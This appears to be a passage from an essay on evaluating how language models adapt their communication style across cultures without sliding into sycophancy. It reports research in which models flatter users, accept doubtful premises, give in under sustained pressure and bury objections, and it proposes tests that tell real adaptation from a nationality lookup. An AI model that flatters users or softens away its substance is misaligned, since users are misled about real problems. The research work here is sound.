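Research on sycophancy, the tendency of models to flatter users and agree with them too readily, treats such softening as a fault. *Social Sycophancy* (Cheng, Yu and colleagues, 2025) defines social sycophancy as excessive preservation of the user's face, and its ELEPHANT framework measures five kinds. The study compared eight models with people on about 3,000 open-ended requests for personal advice. The models used indirect language in 87% of their answers, compared with 20% for people, offered emotional validation in 76%, compared with 22%, and accepted the user's framing of the problem in 90%, compared with 60%.

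This conflicts with the tests of cultural style. In their instructional prompt, Tenzer and colleagues told GPT-4.5 to use mitigating language that protects the face of both writer and reader. If a model gave Japanese users advice in that style, ELEPHANT would count much of it as sycophantic. Cheng and colleagues compared the models with a single pool of human advice, which can't show how much indirectness people in Japan expect. They also cite research in which people were more likely to take advice when it was polite, so softer wording may sometimes make a warning more effective.

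ELEPHANT offers a way to resolve the conflict because it measures wording and substance separately. Two of its measures, indirect language and emotional validation, concern how the model expresses itself, while the other three concern what it tells the user: whether it endorses wrongdoing, suggests only coping where action is needed, or accepts a doubtful premise. A cultural test could let the first two vary between users and hold the other three to the same standard for everyone.

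Pulipaka, Binkyte and colleagues (2026), in *FIGS*, take this separation further. They criticise ELEPHANT for counting warranted warmth as a failure, and score each conversation separately for sycophancy and for how well the model acknowledges the user's feelings. In their running example, a frustrated team lead wants help with a complaint accusing a colleague of missing a deadline on purpose, but has no evidence of intent. The assistant can acknowledge the frustration, but it should not call the delay deliberate just because the user insists. It can be polite as long as the user can find its conclusion, but it fails if it begins with "the draft looks good" and buries its main objection among minor edits.

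Each test conversation has five messages from a simulated user and five replies. The eight models tested tended to give in under sustained pressure, and became cold when told to put accuracy first. The benchmark probably makes models look worse than they would in ordinary use, because Pulipaka and colleagues wrote two versions of each scenario and preferred one that another model had failed. They also apply the same rules to every user, though some readers may find a conclusion more easily than others. Karen, for example, might miss a polite objection that is plain to Tanaka.

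In practice, support and undue agreement are hard to tell apart. In *BenSyc*, Noshin, Dip and colleagues (2026) sorted 1,078 pairs of posts and comments from Bengali communities on Reddit into five levels: invalidation, neutral, support, validation and escalation. Support comforts someone without endorsing their view of events, while escalation urges them on, as when a commenter told a man who wrote that his girlfriend was ignoring him to start posting pictures with other girls. The best model scored only 61.7 out of 100 at assigning the labels, on an average that weights all five equally.

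Their overall sycophancy rate blurs the distinction again, because it counts support together with validation and escalation. A model that only comforted people would get the worst possible rate. A cultural test that treated warmth as good or bad in itself would have the same problem.

*From Isolated Tasks to Structured Capabilities* defines culturally responsive practice as adapting to a client's values "without diluting clinical or professional integrity", which is a sensible limit. For example, a nurse may deliver a warning about a drug through a patient's family, or after a long preamble, but the patient still has to learn that the drug is dangerous.

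### Settings, questions and cues

Developers can avoid some guesswork by letting users choose the style. A setting for blunt or gentle feedback would work well for Sato and wouldn't require his nationality. But it wouldn't help Dan write to Tanaka, because Dan doesn't know which style to choose. He needs a model that can choose a style to suit Tanaka, and a tool that lets him see and undo the changes it makes.

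An assistant can also ask users which style they prefer. Before commenting on a report, it might offer a choice between a quick list of problems and a gentler review. This is negotiation in Saha and colleagues' sense, and it works for a user from any country. But questions take time, and some people prefer to hint. Asking is most useful when a wrong guess would cause problems and the conversation contains no good clue.

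People often show how they like to talk, and *Don't Box Me In* (2026) describes a system that uses these clues. At the first turn, a language model picks several countries whose communication patterns, in Hofstede's data, best fit what the user has written. The system changes this selection and its weights as the dialogue goes on, so it never settles on one nationality. It then blends the weighted average of the countries' scores with a style inferred directly from the conversation, to avoid relying too much on the scores.

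This is more flexible than a fixed table, but the system may not need to compare users with national styles. If Sato skips the pleasantries and asks short, pointed questions, the system can match his directness without first deciding that he resembles an American or a Dutch person. National data may help most in the first turn or two, when the system has little else to go on.

A model that follows a user's cues can misread them. An angry user may write rudely without wanting a rude reply, and a terse one may be typing on a phone. A model that mirrors a user's manner could also start mirroring their opinions. It should adjust its tone when the user shows a preference, but change its verdict on the sales figures only if the user provides new evidence.

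### Telling competence from a lookup

To distinguish a competent model from one that matches countries with styles, a test needs users whose wishes don't follow from their nationality or language. Suppose that one program looks up the user's nationality and another the language, and that both pair Japan or Japanese with gentle feedback and America or English with blunt feedback:

| User | Writes in | Wants | Nationality lookup | Language lookup |
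|---|---|---|---|---|
| Japanese | Japanese | Gentle feedback | Right | Right |
| Japanese | Japanese | Blunt feedback | Wrong | Wrong |
| Japanese | English | Blunt feedback | Wrong | Right |
| American | Japanese | Gentle feedback | Wrong | Right |
| American | English | Gentle feedback | Wrong | Wrong |

Both programs would get full marks on a test that contained only typical users like the one in the first row. They would also get full marks on a test that named a country and asked for the matching style, even if the test ran over many turns.

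If the users state their wishes outright, any model that follows instructions will pass. Some users should therefore reveal them gradually, for instance by brushing aside praise and asking whether the figures are right or wrong. The researchers could then compare two changes in the model's style:

- **Preference effect:** how much the style changes when the user's wish changes and the country stays the same.
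- **Country effect:** how much it changes when the country changes and the wish stays the same.

Once a user has made clear how they want to be spoken to, that preference should have a large effect on a competent model's style, and the user's country should have almost none. A model that simply matches its style to the user's country would show the opposite pattern. For example, if Sato has made it clear that he wants blunt comments, the model should not start apologizing again when he later mentions his train home to Yokohama.

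Varadarajan and colleagues already score models in a way that a lookup would fail. The score combines the success rates for norms that a simulated patient follows (*F*) and norms that the patient avoids (*A*):

score = 2*FA* / (*F* + *A*)

A program that assumed every patient follows every norm could do well on *F* but would get zero on *A*, and so zero overall, while a model that ignored culture would do badly on *F*. GPT-5.2 scored 0.115 out of 1 when it could read a patient's earlier conversations, and 0.172 when the prompt also told it to look for cultural cues in them. A similar score for conversational style alone would have to exclude the items about diet, family decisions and other practices.

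The test should also include conventions that the model cannot have memorised, such as the invented norms that Liu and colleagues tried on a small scale. People from the relevant groups should judge the styles, because another model may have the same stereotypes as the one being tested. Readers who have seen only the model's feedback, not the original report, should say what is wrong with the report and how soon Sato must fix it. If readers of the gentle version miss the error in the sales total more often than the others, the model has changed the content along with the style.
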